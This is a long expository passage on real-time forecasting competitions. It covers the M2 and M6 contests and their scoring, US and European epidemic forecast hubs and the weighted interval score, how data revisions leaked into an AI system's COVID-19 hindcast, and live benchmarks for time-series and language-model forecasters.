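Most of the M competitions scored forecasts of data that the organisers already held. The two exceptions were M2, a small contest that began in 1987, and M6, in which entrants forecast financial markets and made simulated investments in them for a year, starting in 2022.

### M2: two rounds, a year apart

Critics of the first M competition objected that real forecasters know more than the past values of a series. For example, they may know that a competitor faces a strike or that their own company plans a steep price increase. Makridakis, Chatfield and colleagues (1993), in *The M2-competition*, tested whether such knowledge helps. They gave five forecasters 29 series, 23 from four companies and six on the wider economy, and let them ask the companies for any information they wanted.

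According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M2 competition*, forecasters received the first data in summer 1987 and an update in October, and had until the end of November to submit forecasts for the 15 months from October 1987 to December 1988. A year later they received new data and an analysis of their first forecasts, then forecast another 15 months. October 1987 had ended before the first deadline, so M2 was not strictly a real-time contest for that month, although the data stopped in September.

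The extra information made little or no difference. The forecasts were about as accurate as those in M1, whose entrants had no contact with the companies. M2 had only five forecasters and two rounds, so it is weak evidence that inside knowledge is useless. The organisers had also multiplied each company's figures by a constant to keep them secret. Forecasters could therefore use knowledge of percentage changes, such as a strike expected to cut sales by a fifth, but not of absolute changes, such as a customer ordering 500 fewer units. Chris Chatfield, one of the paper's authors, praised the design but thought forecasters still had less access to the companies than they would in a real job.

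M2's entrants had only one chance to learn from feedback. *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* found that accuracy improved significantly in an online contest where entrants saw their scores at once and could revise their forecasts. But organisers can give instant scores only if the outcomes already exist, so some of that gain may have come from fitting forecasts to the test data, which is impossible in a live contest.

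### The rules of M6

The *efficient market hypothesis* holds that prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market. Most professional funds fail to beat it, but a few investors, such as Warren Buffett, have done far better for decades. According to the University of Nicosia's *M6 competition*, the contest aimed to help explain this puzzle and to learn whether accurate forecasts lead to better investments.

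Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) describe the rules in *The M6 forecasting competition*. The contest covered 100 assets: 50 stocks of large US companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares, bonds or commodities that trade like a single share. The organisers named the assets, and entrants could use any information they could find.

After a trial month, the competition ran for 12 rounds, with deadlines every fourth Sunday from 6 March 2022 to 8 January 2023. Each target period was the four weeks after the deadline, so the periods did not overlap, and entrants knew their score for one round before they submitted the next. In the Rodeo, entrants had to submit forecasts for at least two more rounds before they knew a round's score.

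For each of the 100 assets, a team gave an investment weight and the probability that the asset would finish in each of five ranks. At the end of the round, the organisers sorted the assets by return into five groups of 20, from rank 1 (the worst returns) to rank 5 (the best). Entrants did not have to predict the market as a whole, because an asset that lost 5% would still get rank 5 if at least 80 others lost more.

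The weights described a portfolio, where 0.5 meant putting half the money into an asset and −0.2 meant betting a fifth of the money on a fall in an asset's price (a *short* position). The absolute values of the weights had to add up to between 0.25 and 1. The organisers scored a portfolio by its *information ratio*, the total return divided by the standard deviation of the daily returns, which rewards steady gains.

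The competition awarded $300,000 in prizes for forecasts, portfolios and a "duathlon", which ranked teams by the average of their forecast and portfolio ranks. There were prizes for each quarter and for the whole year.

### The ranked probability score for one asset

The score for an asset compares the cumulative forecast with the cumulative outcome:

RPS = (1/5) × Σⱼ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)², for j = 1 to 5.

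Fⱼ is the probability the team gave to the asset finishing in rank j or lower. Oⱼ is 1 if the asset finished in rank j or lower, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0.

Suppose a team gives an asset probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 20% for ranks 1 to 5. The cumulative forecast is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. If the asset finishes in rank 4, the cumulative outcome is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared gaps are 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0, which add up to 0.14, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.028. If the asset finishes in rank 1, every Oⱼ is 1 and the score is 0.468. Rank 5 gives a lower score than rank 1, 0.148, because the team put most of its probability on or near rank 5.

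The forecasting benchmark was a probability of 20% for every rank. Its cumulative forecast is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and its score depends on where the asset finishes:

| Final rank | Sum of squared gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.60 | 0.12 |
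| 5 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0 = 1.20 | 0.24 |

Without ties, exactly 20 assets finish in each rank, so the benchmark's average score is (0.24 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.24)/5 = 0.16 in every round. This is a big advantage over the Rodeo's CFSv2 benchmark, whose poor forecasts in one year made entrants look more skilful.

A team can beat the benchmark's average score of 0.16 without predicting which prices will rise. The M6 list included a fund of short-term US government bonds, whose price hardly moves, so its return usually falls near the middle of the 100 assets. If its true chances are 60% for rank 3 and 20% each for ranks 2 and 4, a team that reports these chances has an expected score of 0.064, compared with 0.096 for the benchmark. Reporting the true chances for ten such assets would lower a team's average from 0.160 to about 0.157, a 2% improvement. The most accurate teams in M6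 improved on the benchmark by less than 2.5%.

### Results

In total, 226 teams entered, and the 163 that submitted from the first round were eligible for the main prizes. The investment benchmark, a portfolio with equal amounts in all 100 assets, returned 0.5% over the contest.

| Result over the contest | Teams | Share of 163 |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts than the benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
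| Better portfolio than the benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Both | 11 | 6.7% |
| More accurate forecasts in all 12 rounds | 3 | 1.8% |
| Better portfolio in all 12 rounds | 0 | 0% |

The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the benchmark, and the mean was 0.179. Only 38 teams beat the benchmark, 25 submitted its own forecasts of 20% for every outcome, and about 100 did worse. Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the reason. Even when the teams that beat the benchmark gave an outcome a probability well above 30%, it happened less often than they forecast.

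Averaging the teams' forecasts reduced this problem. The average over all 138 teams with original forecasts beat the benchmark, although most of the individual teams did not. Averages of only the top 5, 10 or 15% of teams also beat the best single team, but the organisers chose those groups after seeing the results, so nobody could have used them at the time.

### Accurate forecasts and good investments

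The organisers expected a weak link between forecast accuracy and investment performance, and found almost none. The correlation between the two scores was 0.04 among the 138 teams. In the table, 6.7% of teams beat both benchmarks, which is the share expected if doing well at one task had no bearing on the other (23.3% of 28.8%).

Among the top fifth of teams by overall rank, the correlation was 0.7. This is hard to interpret because the overall rank is the average of the two ranks, so a team with mediocre forecasts can only get into the group with an excellent portfolio. Choosing teams this way creates a relationship between the scores even if there is none among all teams.

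Many teams apparently did not invest according to their forecasts. The portfolio weights of 42 teams had almost no relation to their forecast ranks, and 16 teams tended to bet against their own forecasts. The organisers therefore built new portfolios from the submitted forecasts, using a model of how much each asset's price varies and how the assets move together. With these portfolios, the average information ratio of the ten most accurate forecasters rose from 0.23 to 0.87. The average for the ten best investors fell from 2.05 to 0.65, so their forecasts do not explain most of their success. Makridakis and colleagues concluded that these investors may have benefited from luck.

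The gain for the best forecasters probably overstates the value of forecasting, because the organisers picked those ten teams after their forecasts had turned out well. The same method made results worse for the least accurate fifth of submissions, with a median ratio of −3.2 instead of −1.4. A method that follows forecasts closely is useful only if the forecasts are good, which a team can't be sure of in advance.

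Knowing that a bond fund will finish in the middle improves a team's forecast score and helps it limit its risk, but is little help in choosing assets with high returns. This may be one reason why the two scores were unrelated.

### Submissions that nobody updated

If a team did not submit in a round, the organisers reused its latest submission. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in all 12 rounds, and 39 submitted only once. The share of entries that were new fell from 63.6% in the second round to 27.9% in the last, when 17.3% of entries dated from the first round, ten months earlier.

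Reusing old entries lets the competition score every team on the same rounds, but teams may then forecast at different horizons. In the last round, a new forecast covered the four weeks after the deadline, while a forecast reused from March 2022 had been made 44 weeks before that period began.

This makes it harder to compare methods. A forecast of equal probabilities doesn't get worse with age, and a forecast that a bond fund will finish in the middle probably gets only a little worse, but one based on the latest company news may be worthless after two months. The ranking therefore penalises methods that depend on fresh information if their users drop out, even if the methods work well when run every month. The organisers also can't tell a team that gave up from one that deliberately kept its portfolio.

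All five winners of the forecasting prize updated their submissions in every round, as did four of the five investment winners. If updating were unrelated to winning, the chance that all five forecasting winners would come from the 26 teams that updated every round would be less than one in 10,000. But it isn't clear which caused which, because a team near the top of a public leaderboard has more reason to continue than a team in 120th place. Across all teams, the number of submissions had little correlation with performance. Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency*, analysed the same teams and concluded that consistent performance mattered more than engagement for making profitable investments, though regular updates and luck both helped in many cases.

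Hardly anyone dropped out of a much smaller contest, described in *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2022). Students on a course at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany submitted weekly forecasts of a German stock index and of the temperature and wind speed in Berlin, and 17 of the 18 took part throughout the 14 weeks.

The students had reasons to keep forecasting that M6's entrants lacked. They failed the course if they skipped more than two submissions. Most were graded on a paper about their methods, not on their accuracy, so a student in last place had as much reason to continue as the leader. They also discussed the forecasts with the instructors every week. M6 lasted more than three times as long and rewarded only a few top teams, and its quarterly prizes attracted few new entrants after the start.

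The course also treated missing forecasts differently, giving each one a score 1% worse than the worst average score of any participant for that target. This gives everyone a strong reason to submit, but it would be harsh in an open contest, where a good forecaster who missed a few rounds could fall far down the ranking.

The share of students who beat the benchmark did not rise over the 14 weeks for any of the three targets. Bracher and colleagues suspect that other effects, such as a move to more complex methods, may have outweighed any learning.

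### Luck and skill over one year

The Karlsruhe students' results show how much harder markets are to forecast than the weather. Many students beat the wind speed benchmark, but most did worse than the stock index benchmark.

The investment scores in M6 are also very noisy. The contest had 238 trading days. If a portfolio has no expected gain and its daily returns are independent, its total return has a standard deviation of √238, or about 15, times that of a single day. Its information ratio therefore has a standard deviation of about 15 through luck alone. The best team in M6 scored 32.9, just over two standard deviations above zero. Among 148 teams with no skill and independent luck, two or three would be expected to score that high. (The other 15 teams submitted the benchmark portfolio.)

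Filip Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' results were compatible with equal ability. The standard test is unreliable with so many teams and so few days. When Staněk simulated contests among 163 equally good teams, the test found a difference every time. A corrected version had the right error rate in the simulations. On the real M6 portfolios it gave a p-value of 0.926, which is no sign of a difference in ability. Staněk also simulated teams that picked their portfolios at random. The top 1% of these teams scored above 29.8 on average, while the top 1% of real teams scored above 26.2.

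One year is too short to detect anything but a very large difference between teams, so this does not prove that they were all equally good. Investors usually measure return relative to risk with the *Sharpe ratio*, expressed on a yearly scale. Luck gives the measured ratio a standard deviation of about 1 over one year, and about 1/√T over T years. Distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero at two standard deviations would therefore take about 16 years of results. The organisers say they cannot accept or reject the efficient market hypothesis on their data, and would have preferred a contest of two to five years.

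Even a long record may not predict future performance. Makridakis and colleagues point out that Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, did far better than the S&P 500 index of large US companies from 1965 to 2002, but only about as well as the index from 2003 to 2022.

Only one of the 148 teams in M6 beat the investment benchmark in all four quarters. About nine would have done so if each team had had an even chance in each quarter. The number was probably lower because most teams were less exposed to the market than the benchmark was. In the eighth round the benchmark lost 7.3% and the average team only 1.9%, but in the ninth the benchmark gained 11.0% and the average team 2.8%. Less exposed teams do better than the benchmark when markets fall and worse when markets rise, so they rarely beat it in every quarter.

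How well the teams appear to have done also depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) found that only 28% of teams had a higher return than the equal-weighted portfolio, but about 69% beat the S&P 500, which lost 4.4% over the same period. Most teams did no better than random portfolios, whether these only bought assets or also bet on price falls. The researchers also tested following the teams with the best recent results, and found it hard to identify skilled investors this way.

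Some teams may not have been trying to maximise their expected score. Staněk shows that a team with no ability to predict returns can improve its chance of winning by watching the leaderboard. A team that is behind should hold a portfolio unlike its rivals', because it can only catch up if its returns differ from theirs, while a leader should hold one similar to theirs. The submitted portfolios are consistent with this behaviour, which makes the final ranking an even weaker guide to investment ability.

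The evidence of forecasting skill is stronger. A team with no useful information that departs from the benchmark's 20% forecasts has a worse expected score than the benchmark, so it should have at most about an even chance of beating the benchmark in a round. Its chance of doing so in all 12 rounds is then at most about 1 in 4,096. With 138 such teams, this should happen about once every 30 contests, but three teams did it in M6. The rounds may not be fully independent, since a lucky bet on one sector could help a team for months. Still, three teams are hard to explain by luck, even though their advantage was small and may have come mostly from knowing which assets were volatile.

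The organisers suggest that future contests collect code instead of forecasts, which would give more than a year of evidence without losing entrants. They did not ask for code in M6 because doing so would have excluded entrants who rely on judgment, and because they thought expert investors would refuse to reveal their methods. Only 14 entries relied purely on judgment. These had worse portfolios on average than the data-driven entries but slightly better forecasts, with an average score of 0.175 against 0.182.

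## Weekly epidemic forecasts: influenza and COVID-19 forecast hubs

After M6 ended, its organisers averaged the teams' forecasts to see how well the average would have done. During an epidemic, a *forecast hub* collects forecasts from many teams every week, in one format, and combines them into an *ensemble* for health officials. The coordinators also score every team against the same outcomes, which makes a hub a real-time competition, although finding a winner is not its main purpose.

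The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began an influenza forecasting challenge, now called FluSight, in the winter of 2013–14. It has repeated the challenge every winter except 2020–21, when there was little flu. CDC's *flu forecasting* (2026) has forecasts from November 2026. In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A European hub followed in March 2021.

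### What teams submit and how a hub combines it

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) describe the US hub's format in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Each week, a team forecast the number of deaths that each state would report in each of the next four weeks, giving 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every state and week. If the 97.5% quantile for Ohio in a given week was 300, the team estimated a 97.5% chance that Ohio would report no more than 300 deaths that week. For the 50 states alone, a full submission contained 4,600 numbers each week.

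The benchmark, which the hubs call the *baseline*, repeats the latest weekly count as its median forecast. It sets the spread around the median from past week-to-week changes.

The ensemble takes the median of all the teams' values at each quantile. Both COVID-19 hubs switched from the mean to the median because one extreme forecast can distort a mean. If five teams forecast 100, 105, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,087 and the median is 110. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of building the European ensemble. Using the median instead of the mean made more difference than giving extra weight to models with a good record.

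The hubs enforced deadlines less strictly than M6 or the Rodeo. Cramer and colleagues count 230 of 3,555 submissions (6%) that teams sent or changed more than a day late. The hub accepted the teams' statements that they were correcting errors in their code and had used only data available before the deadline.

### FluSight's early score and why it changed

In FluSight's first years, teams forecast *influenza-like illness*, the share of doctor visits by patients with flu-like symptoms. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes the weekly targets, which were the season's timing and intensity and the short-term trend, nationally and in ten regions.

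Nicholas Reich and colleagues (2019) compared influenza forecasts from 22 models with a historical seasonal average over the seven seasons from 2010 to 2017, as ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* reports. More than half of the models were consistently better than this average at one to three weeks ahead. Four teams then combined 21 models into a weighted ensemble for 2017–18. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, the ensemble came second in that season's challenge and beat CDC's simple average of all the entries.

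At that time, FluSight teams divided their probability among narrow ranges of illness or among weeks. The ordinary logarithmic score, which is proper, is the logarithm of the probability a team gave to the range or week that occurred. FluSight also gave credit for near misses. For the peak week, it took the logarithm of the total probability on the true week and the weeks on either side. For the level of illness, it counted every range within half a percentage point of the outcome.

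This makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the peak will fall in one of five weeks, with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. An honest report earns credit for 30% if the peak comes in week 1 or 5, 70% if it comes in week 2 or 4, and 80% if it comes in week 3, so its expected logarithm is −0.47. Putting a third of the probability on each of the three middle weeks and none on the others raises the expected logarithm to −0.38. FluSight converted its published scores back to probabilities, which here gives 0.62 for the honest report and 0.68 for the other. Health officials would see no chance of a peak in week 1 or 5 in the better-scoring report, although the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of one. The score therefore favoured somewhat overconfident models, even if no team was trying to exploit it.

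Johannes Bracher, a statistician, made this criticism in a 2019 letter to the journal PNAS. Reich and colleagues replied that they had chosen the score because health officials could easily interpret it as showing how much probability a team put on values close enough to the truth for practical purposes. That is a good reason to publish the score but not to rank teams by it. FluSight changed to the ordinary logarithmic score for the 2019–20 season.

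The logarithmic score did not suit the COVID-19 hubs because it needs a full probability distribution and the hubs collected only quantiles. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out a replacement, the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which both the COVID-19 hubs and FluSight now use.

### The weighted interval score

Each pair of quantiles forms an interval. The 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, form an interval that should contain the outcome half the time. If an interval runs from l to u and should miss the outcome with probability α, its score is

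IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises wide intervals and the second penalises misses. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 deaths when the outcome is 30. The width is 20, the miss is 10, and 2/α is 4, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. A more cautious team with an interval from 25 to 75 would score 50. If the outcome had been 50, the cautious team would still have scored 50, but the other team would have scored 20.

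The WIS combines the intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] ÷ (K + ½),

where y is the outcome and K is the number of intervals, which is 11 for 23 quantiles. With just the one interval from 40 to 60 and a median of 50, an outcome of 30 gives (10 + 15)/1.5 = 16.7. A team that put every quantile at 50 would score 20, which is simply its absolute error. The WIS is therefore in the same units as the counts, deaths in this case. It also equals twice the average pinball loss, the score in the M5 uncertainty competition, and it is proper.

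Because forecast errors are measured in deaths or admissions, large states dominate the average. To reduce this effect, FluSight has scored the logarithms of the counts since 2023–24, so forecasting 200 admissions when there are 100 gets the same penalty as forecasting 2,000 when there are 1,000. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored the forecasts both ways. One Johns Hopkins model came last in 2022–23 on ordinary counts, with 88% more error than the baseline, but had 18% less error than the baseline on logarithms, presumably because it had made a few huge errors where counts were high. The top five models were the same on both scales. Logarithms are fairer to small states, but they also give less weight to the winter peak, when hospitals most need a good forecast.

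### Comparing models that skipped different weeks

Most teams miss some weeks or states. The hubs do not carry old forecasts forward, as M6 did, and a plain average would reward a team for skipping the hard weeks. Cramer and colleagues therefore calculate a *relative WIS* from comparisons between every pair of models:

1. For each pair, divide one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the targets that both forecast.
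2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios against all the models, including a ratio of 1 against itself.
3. Divide each model's result by the baseline's, so that the baseline gets exactly 1.

A relative WIS of 0.8 then means about 20% less error than the baseline. If nobody skips anything, the result is simply the ratio of the two average scores. Here is an invented example with one quiet week and one surge:

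| Model | WIS, quiet week | WIS, surge | Plain average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
| A | 9 | skipped | 9 | 0.79 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.76 |

Model A's ratios are 0.9 against the baseline, 0.9 against B and 1 against itself, with a geometric mean of 0.932. The baseline's ratios are 1.11, 1.5 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1.186. Dividing A's mean by the baseline's gives 0.79. The pairwise method puts B slightly ahead of A, although A looks more than twice as good as B by plain averages.

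The method still scores A higher than its 10% improvement over the baseline in the one week it forecast, because A gets extra credit for beating B, a model that did well in the surge. This assumes that A would have kept its lead over B during the surge, which nobody can check. The hubs limit the problem by requiring minimum participation, which was 60% of weeks in the US COVID-19 evaluation and is 75% of all forecasts in FluSight.

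In 2022–23 the InfluPaint model submitted 76% of the FluSight forecasts and had an average WIS of 61.1, apparently better than the baseline's 67.7. After correction for the missing forecasts, its relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline, so it had mostly missed weeks or states that were hard to forecast.

### How many models beat the baseline

The table counts only the models that teams submitted and that met the participation rule, leaving out the hub's own baseline and ensemble.

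| Evaluation | Outcome | Models better than the baseline | Models better than the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 hub, April 2020 to October 2021 | Deaths | 17 of 26 | 0 |
| FluSight 2021–22 | Hospital admissions | 5 of 21 | 1 |
| FluSight 2022–23 | Hospital admissions | 11 of 16 | 4 |
| FluSight 2023–24 (logarithms) | Hospital admissions | 19 of 28 | 1 |

The figures for the first three rows come from Cramer and colleagues and from Mathis and colleagues, and those in the last row come from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Between a quarter and two-thirds of the models beat a forecast of "the same as last week", so many teams with elaborate models did no better than that simple forecast.

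The share of models that beat the baseline also depends on how hard the baseline is to beat that season. In 2022–23, US flu admissions rose rapidly to 26,600 a week in early December and then fell quickly. The baseline repeats the last value, so it forecasts poorly when counts change that fast. This is probably one reason more models beat it that season than the year before. Teams also had more data on hospital admissions by then, since FluSight had adopted them as its target only in 2021–22.

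The US COVID-19 ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline, which was only slightly better than two of the best single models, at 0.63 and 0.64. The ensemble's main strength was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. However, it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. This would be expected of a median, which is seldom the most extreme forecast and so seldom happens to be the closest.

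European results were similar. Sherratt and colleagues collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over 52 weeks. The ensemble had a better relative score than 83% of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* was smaller and covered only ten weeks in late 2020. Its ensembles did well but did not clearly dominate. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers Europe's current hub, which forecasts respiratory illness in 26 countries. The hub's ensemble did better than the baseline and the individual models over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25.

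*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons up to 2024–25. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every season. No type of model, whether statistical, mechanistic (simulating how infection spreads) or machine learning, was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may improve with experience, but the same pattern would appear if poor forecasters dropped out sooner.

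Ten models qualified for the FluSight evaluation in both 2021–22 and 2022–23, and the scores that Mathis and colleagues report for them give a rank correlation of about 0.83 between the two seasons. This is strong evidence of lasting differences between models, although the correlation is high partly because some models were very poor and so easy to tell apart from the good ones. The top of the ranking is less stable: the leading model changed from season to season between 2021–22 and 2023–24, and the 2022–23 winner, from Northeastern University, had been slightly worse than the baseline a year earlier.

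Some of these changes reflect teams revising their methods while keeping the same model name. InfluPaint ranked 20th of 27 by relative WIS in 2023–24 and was among the top models in 2024–25, after its developers revised the algorithm and training data, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). In its *season summary 2025*, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, calls its own entry a "moving target" that changed several times.

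### Longer horizons and turning points

Errors grow with the horizon. In the US COVID-19 hub, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. But skill relative to the baseline improved:

| Horizon | Baseline's average WIS | Best model's average WIS | Models better than the baseline |
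|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 |

The best model's advantage rose from 30% to 43%. Last week's count predicts next week's well but next month's poorly, so a model that captures the trend has a larger advantage at four weeks. An organiser could therefore make entrants look more skilful by choosing a longer horizon, even though the forecasts would be less accurate and less useful.

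In Europe, the ensemble forecast cases less well at longer horizons, but its performance on deaths stayed stable over four weeks. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so today's cases help predict next month's deaths. Cases have no such early signal. For horizons beyond two weeks, Sherratt and colleagues advise users to rely more on death forecasts than on case forecasts.

Forecasts were worst when the epidemic changed direction or speed. During four US COVID-19 waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the worst weeks of the 2022–23 flu season, the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of states and territories for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026)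 again noted that accuracy had fallen during rapid changes.

An ensemble can hardly avoid missing a turning point when most of its models extend the current trend, because the median follows the majority even if a few models predict the turn. Unlike the weather, an epidemic can also change in response to its forecast. A warning of a surge can lead people to avoid crowds, which makes the surge smaller.

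Officials need forecasts most at turning points, but Cramer and colleagues warn that ranking models by how well they predicted those points would reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, including when none occur. A model that forecast a surge every week would score well if only the weeks in which a surge began were counted. Scoring all the weeks avoids this, but most weeks are uneventful, so a good average is weak evidence of how well a model will predict the next turning point. Forecasts for 50 states also don't provide 50 independent tests of a turning point, because waves tend to hit many states together.

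### Revised counts

Hospitals and health departments often report late or correct their figures, so a week's official count can keep changing for weeks. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for last week and later corrects this to 160. A live forecaster who trusts the first figure will forecast about 100 for the coming week. A hindcast made a year later from the corrected data will start from 160 and look far more skilful.

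Organisers have to decide which version of the data counts as the outcome, and hubs generally use a late one. Cramer and colleagues scored deaths with data as of 16 November 2021 and left out the two most recent weeks because those figures might still have changed. CDC scored the 2023–24 season with data from 3 May 2024, two days after submissions ended. A late version is closer to the truth, but entrants then have to predict corrections to the data as well as the epidemic.

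In the European evaluation, Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts for the week of any data point that later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after. This keeps bad data from lowering the scores of good models, but it also removes the weeks in which a team that had learned to allow for late reports would have gained most.

Revisions to the admissions data in FluSight are usually small. In 2021–22, 94% of updates changed a state's weekly count by fewer than 10 admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23. But the few large revisions can change the result of a forecast comparison, as a dispute over an AI system showed.

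In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google presented ERA, a system in which a language model writes and rewrites forecasting programs and a search procedure keeps developing those that score best. They tested it retrospectively on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. Its average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the hub ensemble's 29.1.

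Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, reanalysed the forecasts. ERA had used the corrected counts, while the teams in the hub had only the early ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
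|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the data were hardly revised, ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference between the two. In those cases the ensemble had relied on misleading early figures that were not in ERA's input data.

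Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the gain. The table supports this conclusion but does not rule out a small real advantage. Revisions are largest around holidays, when forecasting is harder anyway, so a better model might gain more in those weeks even without leaked data. A hindcast can avoid leakage by using saved copies of the data as they stood on each issue date.

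A live test avoids it altogether, and Google ran one the following winter. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasts the team submitted to the US hubs during the 2025–26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. Their entry was an ensemble of programs written by the AI system. It consistently matched or beat the hubs' own ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

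These real-time forecasts are much better evidence than the hindcast, because nobody had the corrected counts when they were due. They also test a different system, since the earlier version picked a single program and the new one combined many. Leading in three diseases is less impressive than leading in three separate winters, but the new system matched or beat strong hub ensembles. Over two flu seasons, only one of the teams' models beat FluSight's ensemble both times.

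## Live tests of AI forecasters and time-series models

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call it *feature leakage* when a model's inputs contain information nobody had at the time of the forecast, such as the corrected counts in Google's COVID-19 hindcast. *Parametric leakage*, in which the model's training data contained the outcomes, is harder to prevent because the information is inside the model.

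### Why hidden data and self-reporting are not enough

A *time-series foundation model* is a large neural network trained on a huge and varied collection of series. Users apply it to new series without retraining it. The Walmart sales withheld during the M5 contest have been public since it ended, so newer models may have trained on them.

Information about fresh, hidden test data can still leak through related data. *TS-Arena* gives the example of bus and metro journeys from the same period. If bus use collapsed in the third week of January, a model trained on the bus figures may forecast a similar collapse on the metro. Contest organisers could not prevent this by keeping the metro figures secret, because somebody else publishes the bus figures.

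Most public test sets therefore rely on developers to report what their models trained on. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, assembled 100 forecasting tasks from public data and ask for such a report on every pretrained model. They replace a model's scores on any task whose data it trained on with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, a model with no reported overlap. Moirai-2.0 had trained on data from 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on data from 10%, and Chronos-2, which ranked first, on none. When they left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that any other model had trained on, the order of the remaining models stayed the same.

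This check is reassuring about the overlap that developers reported, but it can't detect overlap that they missed or concealed, or the indirect kind in the bus example. Shchur and colleagues note that telling from a finished model whether it trained on a given dataset is an unsolved research problem. Some of these researchers also helped build Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt, so they were better placed than their rivals to keep the test data out of training.

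To test language models on past questions, researchers usually pick ones that resolved after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ForecastBench* that these dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer facts. Tests on past questions have nevertheless led to several claims that AI matches the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews these claims and cites a test in which a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The model scored 0.0999 without a statistical adjustment to its probabilities. The review treats such results as inconclusive because of leakage and recommends live tournaments.

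Shchur and colleagues object that live tests are too slow for developing models, because researchers may wait months for the outcomes. The wait depends on the forecast horizon, which can be as short as a day.

### Live rankings of time-series models

*TS-Arena* collects 186 series on electricity prices, consumption and generation from sources in Germany, Finland and the United States. It groups them into 14 challenges, each with a new round every day. In seven challenges, models forecast the next day in 15-minute steps, and in the other seven they forecast the next three days in hourly steps. Each model receives the last 1,000 observations and has 14 or 59 minutes to submit.

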